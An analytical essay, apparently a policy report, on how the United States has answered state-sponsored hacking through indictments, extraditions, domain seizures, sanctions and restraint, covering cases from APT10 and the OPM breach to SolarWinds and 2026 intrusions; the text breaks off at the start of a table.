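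The group installed malware on a provider's computers, stole its administrators' passwords, and used them to enter the networks of the provider's clients. It packed the data it wanted into encrypted files and moved them through other compromised computers before sending them out. A break-in at a single provider could therefore expose many companies that had made no mistake themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the victims were in at least 12 countries and that Britain's Foreign Office publicly accused the group of a "widespread and significant" campaign against the United Kingdom and its allies.

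APT10 also stole from the government. It took information from two NASA centres, broke into an Energy Department laboratory, and compromised more than 40 computers to steal Navy data, including the Social Security numbers of more than 100,000 personnel. The charges against the two defendants therefore cover espionage against federal agencies, but Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, justified the case mainly as a defence of "law-abiding businesses and countries" against cheating. Prosecutors probably would not have brought it for the Navy's records alone. The three counts were conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft; prosecutors did not charge economic espionage. Wire fraud means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, and it carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for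 conspiracy to hack. The charges came up to 12 years after the first intrusions, though the group had still been active in 2018. The Justice Department announced no arrests.

The Anthem indictment followed in May 2019. The hackers had entered the insurer's network in 2014 and copied data on about 78.8 million people in January 2015, including their Social Security numbers, employment details and incomes. Wang and an unidentified man face four counts of conspiracy and damage to computers. The Justice Department did not accuse the Chinese government or explain why the hackers wanted the data. The data would have been useful to an intelligence service, but the indictment described the hackers only as a sophisticated group operating in China. A case like this puts some pressure on the hackers but very little on the state. The indictment came more than four years after the theft, again with no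 announced arrest.

The case over Equifax, a credit reporting agency, was a more important departure. In February 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute over a three-month operation in 2017 that took the personal information of nearly 150 million Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*. The nine-count indictment also accused them of stealing Equifax's trade secrets, which allowed prosecutors to add economic espionage. That charge would probably not have been available if the men had taken the same kind of personal data from a government agency.

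Attorney General William Barr said that the United States does not normally charge members of other countries' armed forces or intelligence services for work they do abroad, but he treated the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data as an exception. This widened the range of hacking that the United States would prosecute. China's army may well have wanted the records to identify American officials with debts, a classic purpose of political espionage, and the United States brought charges anyway. But the data had come from a company and concerned ordinary people, and Barr's exception did not obviously cover spying on a government agency.

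China denied the allegations through its foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, who said that the Chinese government and military "never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets," according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Four Chinese Military Hackers in Huge Equifax Data Breach* (2020). His wording closely follows the 2015 promise and does not rule out stealing personal data for intelligence. The charges came about two and a half years after the Equifax break-in. David Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, acknowledged that the bureau could not take the four men into custody but predicted that "one day, these criminals will slip up," as Digital Trends reported.

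Prosecutors no longer needed a commercial victim by the time they charged the staff of i-Soon in March 2025. The indictment covers hacking from 2016 to 2023. The American victims included the New York State Assembly, news organisations and a religious organisation that had sent missionaries to China. The foreign victims included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. Most of this was political espionage or surveillance of critics, and the commercial element was i-Soon's own profit. Prosecutors charged eight employees and two police officers, roughly two to nine years after the hacking. The same announcement covered two other hackers, one of them linked to the 2024 breach of the Treasury. All twelve were at large.

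These delays weaken the charges as a penalty. By the time an indictment appears, the attacker has usually had years to use the information, and the officials who ordered the operation may have moved on. The delays also make it harder for other states to connect the penalty with the hack.

### Arrests and extraditions

Very few alleged state hackers had reached an American court by 2025. The best-known Chinese intelligence defendant, Xu Yanjun of the Ministry of State Security, mainly recruited human sources. Belgium extradited him in October 2018, making him the first officer of the ministry to be extradited to the United States for trial. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. A state willing to trade for its officers can therefore shorten even a long sentence if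 it holds someone the United States wants back.

In 2026 at least three countries handed over alleged state hackers.

Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in April. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that he worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock, under the direction of officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau. In February 2020 he allegedly told one of the officers that he had broken into a Texas university. Three days later the officer allegedly told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to scientists researching COVID-19. From late 2020, Xu and others allegedly exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, as part of a campaign known as HAFNIUM. The FBI says the campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

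The victims were universities and a law firm with an office in Washington. The hackers allegedly searched the firm's mailboxes for information on particular American policymakers and agencies, using terms that included "Chinese sources" and "MSS". The interest in policymakers was political, but prosecutors did not have to decide which kind of espionage this was, because the nine counts against Xu are for wire fraud, hacking and identity theft.

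The case also shows the value of a sealed indictment. Prosecutors obtained a warrant in November 2023 and kept the charges secret. Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan with his wife (The Record, *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*). The Justice Department unsealed the charges only after the arrest. Xu says the police arrested the wrong man. He pleaded not guilty in Houston (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, remained at large, and China's foreign ministry criticised Italy for the extradition.

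Thailand extradited Denis Obrezko, a Russian, to the United States in June after arresting him the previous November. American prosecutors say he used to work for the FSB and took part in spying by a technology company linked to the Russian government. The targets included American and European companies, government agencies in European countries aligned with NATO, and organisations that support Ukraine. Raymond (2026) reported in *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case* that Obrezko faces one charge, conspiracy to commit computer fraud and abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

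In the latest extradition, Montenegro sent an Iranian, Amir Barati, to the United States in the autumn. American prosecutors accuse him of belonging to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation that allegedly hacked universities, companies and government bodies for Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Arghire, 2026, *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*). Uko (2026), in *Iranian national extradited to US over alleged $3.4 billion state-backed hacking campaign*, put the amount stolen at 31 terabytes of data from more than 300 universities.

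All three men allegedly hacked through a company or an institute. Contractors are probably easier to catch than serving officers, because their employers have less control over where they go on holiday. If so, the risk of arrest falls mainly on people the state can replace. Three extraditions in a year still make travel riskier for contractors, and may raise what a firm such as Powerock has to pay its staff. A PLA officer who never leaves China faces much the same risk as in 2014.

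### What a seizure takes away

To seize a domain or server, an FBI agent submits a sworn affidavit laying out the evidence and asks a judge for a warrant. The judge must find probable cause that somebody used the property for a crime. The government doesn't have to identify the hacker or prepare for a trial, and it can reveal much less of what it knows. Once the judge signs the warrant, the company or registry that controls the domain redirects it to a server run by the authorities, so devices trying to connect to the hackers no longer reach them.

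Courts sometimes also allow the FBI to repair victims' machines. After Microsoft disclosed the HAFNIUM campaign in March 2021, hundreds of American computers still contained web shells, small programs that let the hackers control a server remotely. The owners either did not know or had not acted. In April the department announced that a court had allowed it to clean up those computers. The seizure power worked faster than diplomacy or prosecution. The United States and its partners did not publicly attribute the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security until July, and the case against Xu Zewei took years longer.

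Chinese hackers depend heavily on botnets, which are networks of infected devices that an operator controls. Many of the devices are home routers and cameras. A hacker in China who sends traffic through a router in Ohio looks like a local customer. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counted three disruptions of these botnets since December 2023. The KV botnet, which the United States disrupted that month, had been active since at least February 2022. Its users included Volt Typhoon, a group that broke into American critical infrastructure to prepare for possible sabotage. Raptor Train, which the authorities disrupted in September 2024, dated from May 2020. A Chinese technology company ran it, and the Justice Department linked it to another state-sponsored group, Flax Typhoon.

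The hackers used one network for almost two years and the other for more than four. In a seizure, they lose the infected devices, the time it takes to rebuild, and any operations that depended on the network that day. But a new domain costs a few dollars, and insecure routers are plentiful. Uren cites a report by the network company Lumen that JDY, a sister network of the KV botnet, had more than doubled in size since the 2023 operation.

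### The seizure of QScan and QTRouter

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. According to the Justice Department (2026), the group that built them calls itself QTFY and works for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, adds that some QTFY hackers had served in the PLA and used their contacts there to win work.

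QScan looked for weaknesses. It held more than 200 ready-made exploits (ways to use a software flaw to attack), and on one day in 2024 it carried out over two million scanning and break-in tasks. It also found vulnerable household and office devices, which QTFY added to its botnets. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices and rented servers to hide its origin. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, QTFY exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Chinese government personnel in four parts of China used QTRouter themselves.

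The Justice Department first listed itself, NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several other federal bodies among QTFY's victims. Two days later it changed the text to describe them as "among the targets," and explained that the edits brought the announcement into line with the affidavit. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, noted that hackers target federal agencies almost routinely, whereas a breach harms the people whose data the agency holds. The advisory by the FBI, NSA and CNMF distinguishes more carefully between targets and breaches, though it does not always state whether an attack succeeded.

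| Date | Federal target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Department of Energy | Scanned the network but failed to get in |
| August 2019 | Justice Department, Federal Reserve and NASA | Used an exploit; no result given |
| March 2020 | Department of Health and Human Services | Scanned the network but failed to get in |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and a health services agency | Used exploits for flaws that had no fix yet |
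| March 2026 | Senate | Scanned the network but failed to get in |

Stanciuc reported that investigators confirmed intrusions at Energy Department laboratories. Companies suffered more. In May 2024, QTFY allegedly took data from over 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere, including American defence contractors, banks and universities. The seizure is therefore an open American response to a group that spied on federal agencies, but not a response to that spying alone. China denied the accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

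To support the warrant, the department claimed probable cause to believe that the domains were involved in a conspiracy to launder money, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Under American law, money laundering includes sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, such as hacking. A payment from China to an American company for a domain name can therefore qualify, and the government may then seize the property involved. It did not have to show that QTFY had stolen anything of commercial value.

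The seizures made both platforms inoperable, MeriTalk reported. QTFY had written the domain names into its software, so its devices could not look for the operators elsewhere. To recover, QTFY has to update the software or infect the devices again, as well as get new domains. However, parts of both platforms had already switched to new domains by December 2025, months before the FBI acted, according to the advisory. The advisory's long list of technical indicators may hurt QTFY more than the seizures, since it helps defenders block what remains of the network. The advisory also names companies and intelligence units that had done business with QTFY's employer, which may make some of them more careful about working with it.

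The authorities announced no criminal charges or sanctions with the seizure, although the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said state-sponsored hackers would be "stopped and prosecuted." Neither Uren, writing nine days later, nor MeriTalk mentions any charges or sanctions. The Treasury could probably have designated the company under the sanctions order's new clause on unauthorised access. Prosecutors may also have sealed charges, as they did for 20 months in the case of Xu Zewei. On the public record, QTFY and its employer lost their domains and anonymity, but the people who ran the platforms, and the ministry and army that paid for them, received no personal or financial penalty.

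## The breach of federal personnel records and other cases that drew little penalty

Hackers spied on federal agencies without facing personal penalties long before QTFY. The best-known case is the theft of files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the US government and at the time ran most of its background investigations. In 2015 OPM found that hackers had copied its records on more than 22 million people. Officials called it one of the most damaging cyber thefts in the government's history, but prosecutors have never publicly charged anyone with it.

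### What the files contained

The hackers broke into two OPM systems. One held ordinary personnel records, such as Social Security numbers, job assignments and performance ratings, on 4.2 million current and former employees. The other held background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. Some 3.6 million people appeared in both systems, which makes 22.1 million in all, according to a notice from the federal office that oversees classified information, ISOO (2015). Investigators at first found that the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. In September OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million.

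The background files were much more sensitive. Applicants for a security clearance list their relatives, close friends, former addresses, foreign travel and the people they know abroad. The files could also show whether applicants had consulted anyone about their mental health, used illegal drugs, drunk too much or fallen into debt, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence. Some contained notes from interviews with neighbours and colleagues about the applicant.

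A foreign intelligence service could search such files for officials with debts or secrets and try to recruit or blackmail them. It could also look up which of its own citizens knew American officials. It might identify spies even though the CIA kept its officers' files elsewhere, because an officer posing as a diplomat would be missing from the State Department's records. Fingerprints, which cannot be replaced, could expose an officer who later travelled under another name.

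Michael Hayden, who had led both the CIA and the NSA, said the data would remain useful to China until the people in it "age off," and that there was "no fixing it." In September 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he was deeply worried about blackmail but had not yet seen evidence of it, according to the Associated Press's *Intelligence chief* (2015). The data had not turned up for sale on criminal markets either, which suggested that spies rather than thieves had taken it.

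### Why officials did not blame China

Senior officials at first disagreed about what to say in public. On 24 June 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA, declined to discuss who was responsible. A day later, at the same conference, Clapper called China the "leading suspect," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. China said speculation about its role was neither "responsible nor scientific" but did not explicitly deny involvement. By late July the administration had decided to make no official accusation.

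The officials who explained this to the Washington Post, in the article that SBS carried, stressed the need to protect American sources. Investigators had probably drawn on intercepted communications of officials overseas as well as traces of the intrusion on OPM's own computers. If so, even a vague account of the evidence might have prompted those officials to change how they communicated, and the United States would have lost a source more valuable to it than a public accusation.

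Publishing evidence could have exposed intelligence sources, but a government can accuse another without doing so. Obama blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures within a month of its discovery. When Attorney General Barr announced the Equifax charges in February 2020, he also blamed China for the OPM theft, without offering proof. Any source from 2015 may have mattered less by then, but the accusation still carried no penalty, so protecting sources cannot fully explain why the United States had not punished China for the OPM theft.

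According to a news report quoted in the blog post *Attribution* (2015), Clapper gave the Senate another reason in September 2015. He said officials were not fully confident about where the attack came from, who had carried it out or who had directed it. His statement fits poorly with other officials' private comments that the forensic evidence left little doubt. Both could be right if investigators knew that the hackers were Chinese but were less sure who had given the order. That doubt is reasonable in a country where contractors break into systems on their own initiative and then look for a buyer.

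Criminal charges carried the risk that China would respond by charging American intelligence personnel. "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?" one security official asked the Post. In April 2025, about six weeks after the United States announced the i-Soon charges, police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered rewards for three people whom they accused of hacking for the NSA. Nobody has shown that the i-Soon charges prompted the rewards.

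Many American officials also thought that China had done nothing unusual. Hayden said that if he could have taken such files from China, he "would have done it in a heartbeat," and that he would not have needed to ask the White House. Clapper told the June conference, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." In September he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States practised cyber espionage too, and that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal* reported that John McCain, the committee's chairman, asked whether living in a glass house meant that others should be able "to steal our stuff."

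McCain had a point, because a government can accept that others will spy on it and still punish the spies it catches. Goldsmith (2015), in *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, noted that the United States usually retaliates against the spy and seldom against the spy's country. This custom works badly for hacking because the United States cannot reach a spy at a desk in China, so it has to punish either the country or nobody.

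Critics of the fair-game view pointed to the size of the theft. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former intelligence officer, wrote in The Diplomat's *On the OPM Hack, Don’t Let China Off the Hook* that there was no evidence that American agencies collected medical and other personal details on tens of millions of people of little intelligence value. He wanted Washington to say so loudly and to hold China to international norms on privacy. The contrast he drew with American spying is weaker than he made it sound. Nextgov's *Does NSA Spying Leave the US Without Moral High Ground* pointed out that Snowden's documents showed the NSA had tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad and could collect records on hundreds of millions of people.

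The administration decided not to accuse China in public. But at the end of July the New York Times reported that the administration had decided it must retaliate after all, because the theft was too vast in scope and ambition to treat as traditional espionage. Benton's *Us Decides to Retaliate Against China’s Hacking* summarises the report.

The administration may have held back because of the harm that retaliation was likely to do. Goldsmith had argued in June that China could answer sanctions by accusing the United States of hypocrisy, or retaliate without mentioning the hacking, and that the United States had more to lose, economically and diplomatically, than to gain. He expected any sanctions to be nominal, mainly to show Americans that their government was doing something. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Nextgov that sanctions would almost certainly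 start a spiral that neither country wanted.

Goldsmith applied the same reasoning to China's thefts from companies, but there it looked too pessimistic three months later, when the threat of sanctions helped produce China's promise. The United States may have been able to get that promise because it already said that it did not steal for its own companies, so it could demand the same of China without giving anything up. But it could not ask China to stop spying on the American government without offering to stop spying on China's.

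Robert Knake, the former White House official, thought that restraint would invite more spying. He told the Post that arrests and expulsions of suspected spies were important deterrents during the Cold War, but that a hacker in China or Russia takes no personal risk. Clapper partly agreed, despite his admiration for the hackers. He said in June that such thefts would continue until the United States could create "both the substance and psychology of deterrence" (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*).

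China's own history gives Knake's view some support. Ferraro cites Peter Mattis, a scholar of Chinese intelligence, who wrote that political trouble over earlier spying had made Beijing cautious, and that it grew bolder partly because its leaders may have stopped expecting serious consequences. But arrests and expulsions during the Cold War only made each operation riskier and did not end spying, and Knake could have hoped for little more from a penalty over OPM.

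### What the administration did instead

Clapper told the Senate in January 2017 that the main response to the breach had been to warn people of the risks and strengthen defences (C4ISRNET, 2017). Officials reduced the number of accounts with special privileges, added steps to logging in and fixed critical software flaws across the government. OPM suspended its online system for background forms to make it more secure, and offered the 21.5 million people in the background files at least three years of free identity and credit monitoring. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned amid criticism of how the agency had protected its systems and handled the breach.

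Counterintelligence officers tried to limit China's use of the files, in particular by guarding against attempts to recruit the federal workers described in them. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had also withdrawn officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. These measures reduced China's gain from the theft, and better security made another theft less likely to succeed. Neither penalized China, and withdrawing officers was a loss for the United States.

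According to the New York Times report, officials also studied ways to retaliate, from diplomatic protests and the expulsion of known Chinese agents to economic sanctions. ExecutiveGov's summary says the Justice Department looked into a case against those responsible, and intelligence agencies examined how to break into the network that China uses to censor dissent, as a warning of what the United States could do. The White House press secretary said in June that sanctions under Obama's new order were "on the table," although the order's theft clause did not fit ordinary spying. Goldsmith (2015), in *The United States’ Feckless Cyber Deterrence Policy*, wrote that the administration had decided to act but could not decide how, or whether to do so in public.

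The United States announced no penalty for the breach, but it may have acted in secret. Lewis and Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that American hackers would look for the stolen records on Chinese servers and delete them if they could. The Post's sources indicated in July that nobody had tried this yet, but a later operation would not appear in the public record.

### The arrests in China and in Los Angeles

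People sometimes count two later sets of arrests, one of them in China, as punishment for the breach. In December 2015 the Washington Post reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's state visit in September and had told American officials that these hackers were responsible for the OPM theft. China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the breach a criminal case, not a state-sponsored one. American officials could not confirm that China had the right people, and China did not publish their names.

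If those men were the hackers, their own government chose their punishment and could decide how long it lasted. If they were not, the arrests did China no harm. In either case, China kept the data and could claim that the state was innocent. The timing suggests that the American threat of sanctions over commercial theft may have prompted the arrests. They are therefore better evidence that China wanted a smooth visit than that it was penalized for the OPM breach.

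The FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a malware broker from Shanghai, at Los Angeles airport in August 2017. Prosecutors accused him of supplying hackers with rare malicious software, including a program called Sakula, which investigators had also connected to the OPM and Anthem breaches. The complaint concerned intrusions at American companies and did not mention OPM. He pleaded guilty, spent about 18 months in jail and returned to China.

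This was a real penalty, and it probably made other suppliers wary of visiting the United States, but it was not for stealing the government's files. Prosecutors did not accuse Yu of taking part in that theft, and a Chinese official reading the complaint would have seen another case about companies. Losing one broker two years later can hardly have mattered to the officials who ordered the OPM operation.

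### Restraint over Russia in 2014 and China in 2021 and 2023

The United States had treated Russia similarly. In 2014 American officials discovered intrusions into unclassified networks at the State Department and the White House, which investigators traced to hackers associated with the Russian government. Officials acknowledged this privately but did not publicly accuse Moscow, because they saw the case as traditional espionage. The New York Times later reported that the hackers had read some of Obama's unclassified correspondence. Trade with China therefore does not fully explain American restraint in 2015, since the United States had far less commerce with Russia to protect and had already imposed sanctions on it over Ukraine.

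Security researchers linked the 2014 intrusions to the group that the United States later identified as the SVR's hackers, who went on to run the SolarWinds campaign. That fits Knake's argument, but spying on other governments is also a foreign intelligence service's job, so the later campaign does not show that a penalty in 2014 would have stopped them.

The Biden administration was more willing to name a culprit. In July 2021 the United States said with high confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security had carried out the HAFNIUM attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Britain, the European Union, NATO and other allies issued statements alongside it. The administration imposed no sanctions, although it had punished Russia over SolarWinds three months earlier. When reporters asked about the difference, Biden said that, as he understood it, the Chinese government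 was protecting the hackers rather than doing the hacking itself, a distinction that means little if the hackers are contractors paid by a ministry.

A wish to keep the allies together may explain more. Several of them trade heavily with China and would probably have been slower to join sanctions than a statement. On the same day, the Justice Department unsealed charges against four Chinese nationals over a separate campaign. It later charged Xu Zewei over the Exchange attacks, and he was eventually arrested. Most of the known victims of those attacks were companies, universities and other organisations outside the federal government. The case is evidence that harm to private victims did not guarantee sanctions, but it is weaker evidence of how Washington responds to spying on its own agencies.

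The 2023 theft of officials' email is much closer to the OPM breach. Chinese hackers read the email of American officials who dealt with China, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The stolen messages may have helped China prepare for its talks with the United States that summer.

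Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said China was doing espionage, as nation-states do. Raimondo visited Beijing as planned in August and said she had raised the hacking with Chinese officials. The United States announced no charges or sanctions over it. Microsoft, which ran the email service, drew the heaviest public criticism. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its approach to security. As it had after the OPM breach, the government put most of its visible effort into making further thefts harder.

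### The intrusions of late 2026

In November 2026 news outlets reported several more intrusions at American security agencies. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) said the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use. News broke on 24 November that hackers had entered a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse publicly available information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quoted a source who said that the hackers had not reached classified networks and that the exposure was limited.

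An unclassified system can still be worth spying on. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary who sees what analysts search for can learn American intelligence priorities and blind spots.

At first it was unclear who was responsible, but on 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials now thought China-linked hackers had most likely carried out both intrusions, and another at the Agriculture Department. According to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyber defence. Officials said that AI had probably let them carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Tools like this make each attempt easier, which makes deterrence harder. They may also complicate attribution, because criminals use Artex too,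 so its presence does not identify a state.

So far the response has been almost entirely defensive. The FBI warned organisations about Artex on 13 November, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian federal networks, did the same on 30 November. CISA said it had dealt with numerous incidents involving such tools, some at federal agencies, but did not name the victims or blame a country. By the evening of 4 December none of the affected agencies had publicly said who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, had declined to give details of the database hack because the investigation was still active.

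The White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and CISA declined to comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost much of its staff. China's embassy accused unnamed parties of using cybersecurity to smear China. Press reports up to 6 December mention no charges, sanctions or expulsions over the intrusions.

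The United States may still impose a penalty, but sanctions under the current order would require the Treasury to find that the intrusions posed a significant threat, and officials had not established how serious they were. President Trump has shown little interest in confronting China over spying. Shortly before he met Xi in November, he told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," and added that he thought the United States did it better. His remark was very close to what Hayden and Clapper had said about OPM. He made it before the Times reported that officials were increasingly confident that China was behind these intrusions, so it was not a decision about them.

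## Sanctions and expulsions, including the response to SolarWinds

The United States has punished some state hacking openly and within months, usually through sanctions and in a few cases also by expelling diplomats. Sanctions require neither an arrest nor evidence that would hold up in court. Two of the cases it punished, SolarWinds in 2021 and the breach of the Treasury in late 2024, involved spying on federal agencies. They are the main exceptions to the restraint that officials showed after the OPM breach.

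### What a designation does to an officer, a contractor and a state

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the public list of people and organisations under sanctions. The asset freeze and the ban on dealings also apply to any company in which listed people together own at least half, even if OFAC has not listed it. OFAC can fine banks even for accidental violations, so they use software to check customers and payments for listed names. Many foreign banks do the same, partly because dollar payments often pass through an American bank. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) warns that financial institutions may risk sanctions themselves for certain dealings with listed people.

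Serving intelligence officers seldom own much that the Treasury can freeze. They receive their salaries in roubles or yuan at domestic banks, and their agencies have no Western customers to lose. Sanctions make private trips to the United States impossible and foreign bank accounts hard to get, which matters most to officers who hope to go into business later. The United States can waive even the travel ban when governments want to talk. Igor Korobov, the head of the GRU, came under American sanctions in December 2016 and reportedly visited Washington in January 2018, along with the heads of Russia's other two main intelligence services.

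A contractor has more to lose because it is a business. It may depend on American software, cloud services or chips, and on banks that deal in dollars. Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity firm that the Treasury sanctioned in April 2021, had foreign customers and belonged to a Microsoft programme that gives security firms early details of software flaws. Microsoft dropped it from the programme, but the firm kept its Russian business and listed its shares on the Moscow stock exchange that December. A contractor that works almost entirely for its own government has even less reason to worry about sanctions.

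Sanctions on a government body can have unexpected effects. When the United States sanctioned the FSB in December 2016, the agency had few American assets to freeze, but it licensed imports of products that use encryption, including ordinary phones and computers. American technology companies could no longer legally apply for those licences. Five weeks later the Treasury issued a general licence allowing them to deal with the FSB to apply. Sanctioning China's Ministry of State Security would probably cause more such problems, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the ministry and many of those companies do business with Americans.

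To hurt a state as a whole, the United States has to restrict that state's borrowing, trade or use of its central bank's reserves. Such measures also hurt American firms and allies that do business there, and the target can retaliate. Officials have a penalty with fewer of these drawbacks, but it hardly affects the people who order the hacking, whereas the broader measures might.

The Treasury says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, not to punish, and it lets people apply for removal from the sanctions list. A contractor could in principle qualify for removal by finding other work, but a serving officer could hardly do so without disobeying orders.

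### North Korea over Sony and Russia over the 2016 election

In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its employees' emails and several unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 2 January 2015, two weeks after the FBI blamed North Korea, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury sanction any official or agency of the North Korean government, whether or not they had been involved in the hack.

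The Treasury sanctioned ten people and three organisations, including North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. All three organisations were already under American sanctions. Most of the ten people represented a state arms dealer, and officials did not accuse any of them of taking part in the hack. The measures therefore put little extra pressure on North Korea and served mainly as a public statement that the United States would answer a destructive attack on a private company. Prosecutors did not publicly charge an alleged hacker, Park Jin Hyok, until September 2018, when the Treasury sanctioned him as well.

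The United States went further in response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election. On 29 December 2016 Obama widened his sanctions order to cover election interference and used it that day to sanction the GRU, the FSB, four senior GRU officers and three companies. He also gave 35 Russian officials 72 hours to leave the country and closed two Russian compounds, as CNN (2016) reported. The Associated Press report *U.S. slaps sanctions on Russia, expels 35 diplomats* (Abdollah and Lederman, 2016) described the package as a response to election hacking and "other meddlesome behavior." The State Department linked the expulsions partly to Russia's harassment of American diplomats in Moscow.

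Five days later, reporters asked why the White House had done so much about Russia and nothing in public about OPM. Josh Earnest, the press secretary, answered that both incidents were malicious but "materially different" in their tactics and ultimate goals (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2017). He said Russia had stolen and released emails to influence an American election, whereas China's hacking had affected the US government without being directed against American democracy.

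When a reporter pressed Earnest on the scale of the OPM theft, he did not dispute it, but he did not think size distinguished the cases. He confirmed that the administration had expelled no Chinese diplomats and announced no response, and declined to say whether it had responded privately. He then cited Xi's September 2015 promise as progress with China, although the promise did not cover spying on governments.

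His distinction fits how American spies see their own work. Michael Hayden, the former CIA and NSA director, said in October 2016 that obtaining a foreign political party's internal emails was honourable espionage, and that the problem was what Russia had done with them afterwards. On that view, the United States would probably not have responded if Russia had read the emails and not released them.

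The reporter who pressed Earnest on OPM had first asked him why the sanctions did not name Vladimir Putin. Earnest said American intelligence agencies had concluded that the order must have come from the highest levels of the Russian government. But he said naming Putin would have been "rather extraordinary" because the United States sanctions a country's leader only in certain circumstances. The penalties reached the head of the GRU, a higher official than in any of the Chinese cases so far, but not the political leadership.

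### How one software update reached agencies and companies

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Federal agencies and private firms bought the same product and received the same updates. Orion needs wide access to the machines it monitors, so whoever controls it can see much of a network and move around in it.

Hackers from the SVR entered SolarWinds' systems in 2019. They planted a program on the server that built Orion from its source code. Each time the server built a new version, the program swapped one source file for a copy containing a backdoor, then put the original back when the build was complete, so an engineer who checked the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the update with its digital certificate, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.

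Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version of Orion from March 2020 onwards. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, checked for security tools that might detect it, and then sent a coded message that let the hackers identify the network's owner. They ignored most of the networks and could switch the backdoor off in those they did not want. In the networks they chose, they installed more tools and stole administrators' credentials. At some victims they forged the tokens that prove to a cloud service that a user has logged in, which let them read email without a password. They also broke into networks by other methods, and some victims had never installed Orion.

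The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The agencies included the Treasury, Commerce and Justice Departments. Many of the companies were technology firms, whose access to their customers' systems could have helped the SVR reach more targets.

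The campaign was, as far as anyone has established, political espionage against government agencies, and the hackers often broke into companies to reach other victims. But nearly all the 18,000 customers, most of which were not government bodies, had to find out whether the hackers had got in.

### What the United States did on 15 April 2021

Biden announced his response to SolarWinds on 15 April 2021, four months after the hack was discovered, together with measures against other Russian conduct. The table separates the measures by the reasons the White House gave for them.

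| Measure | Target | Conduct it answered |
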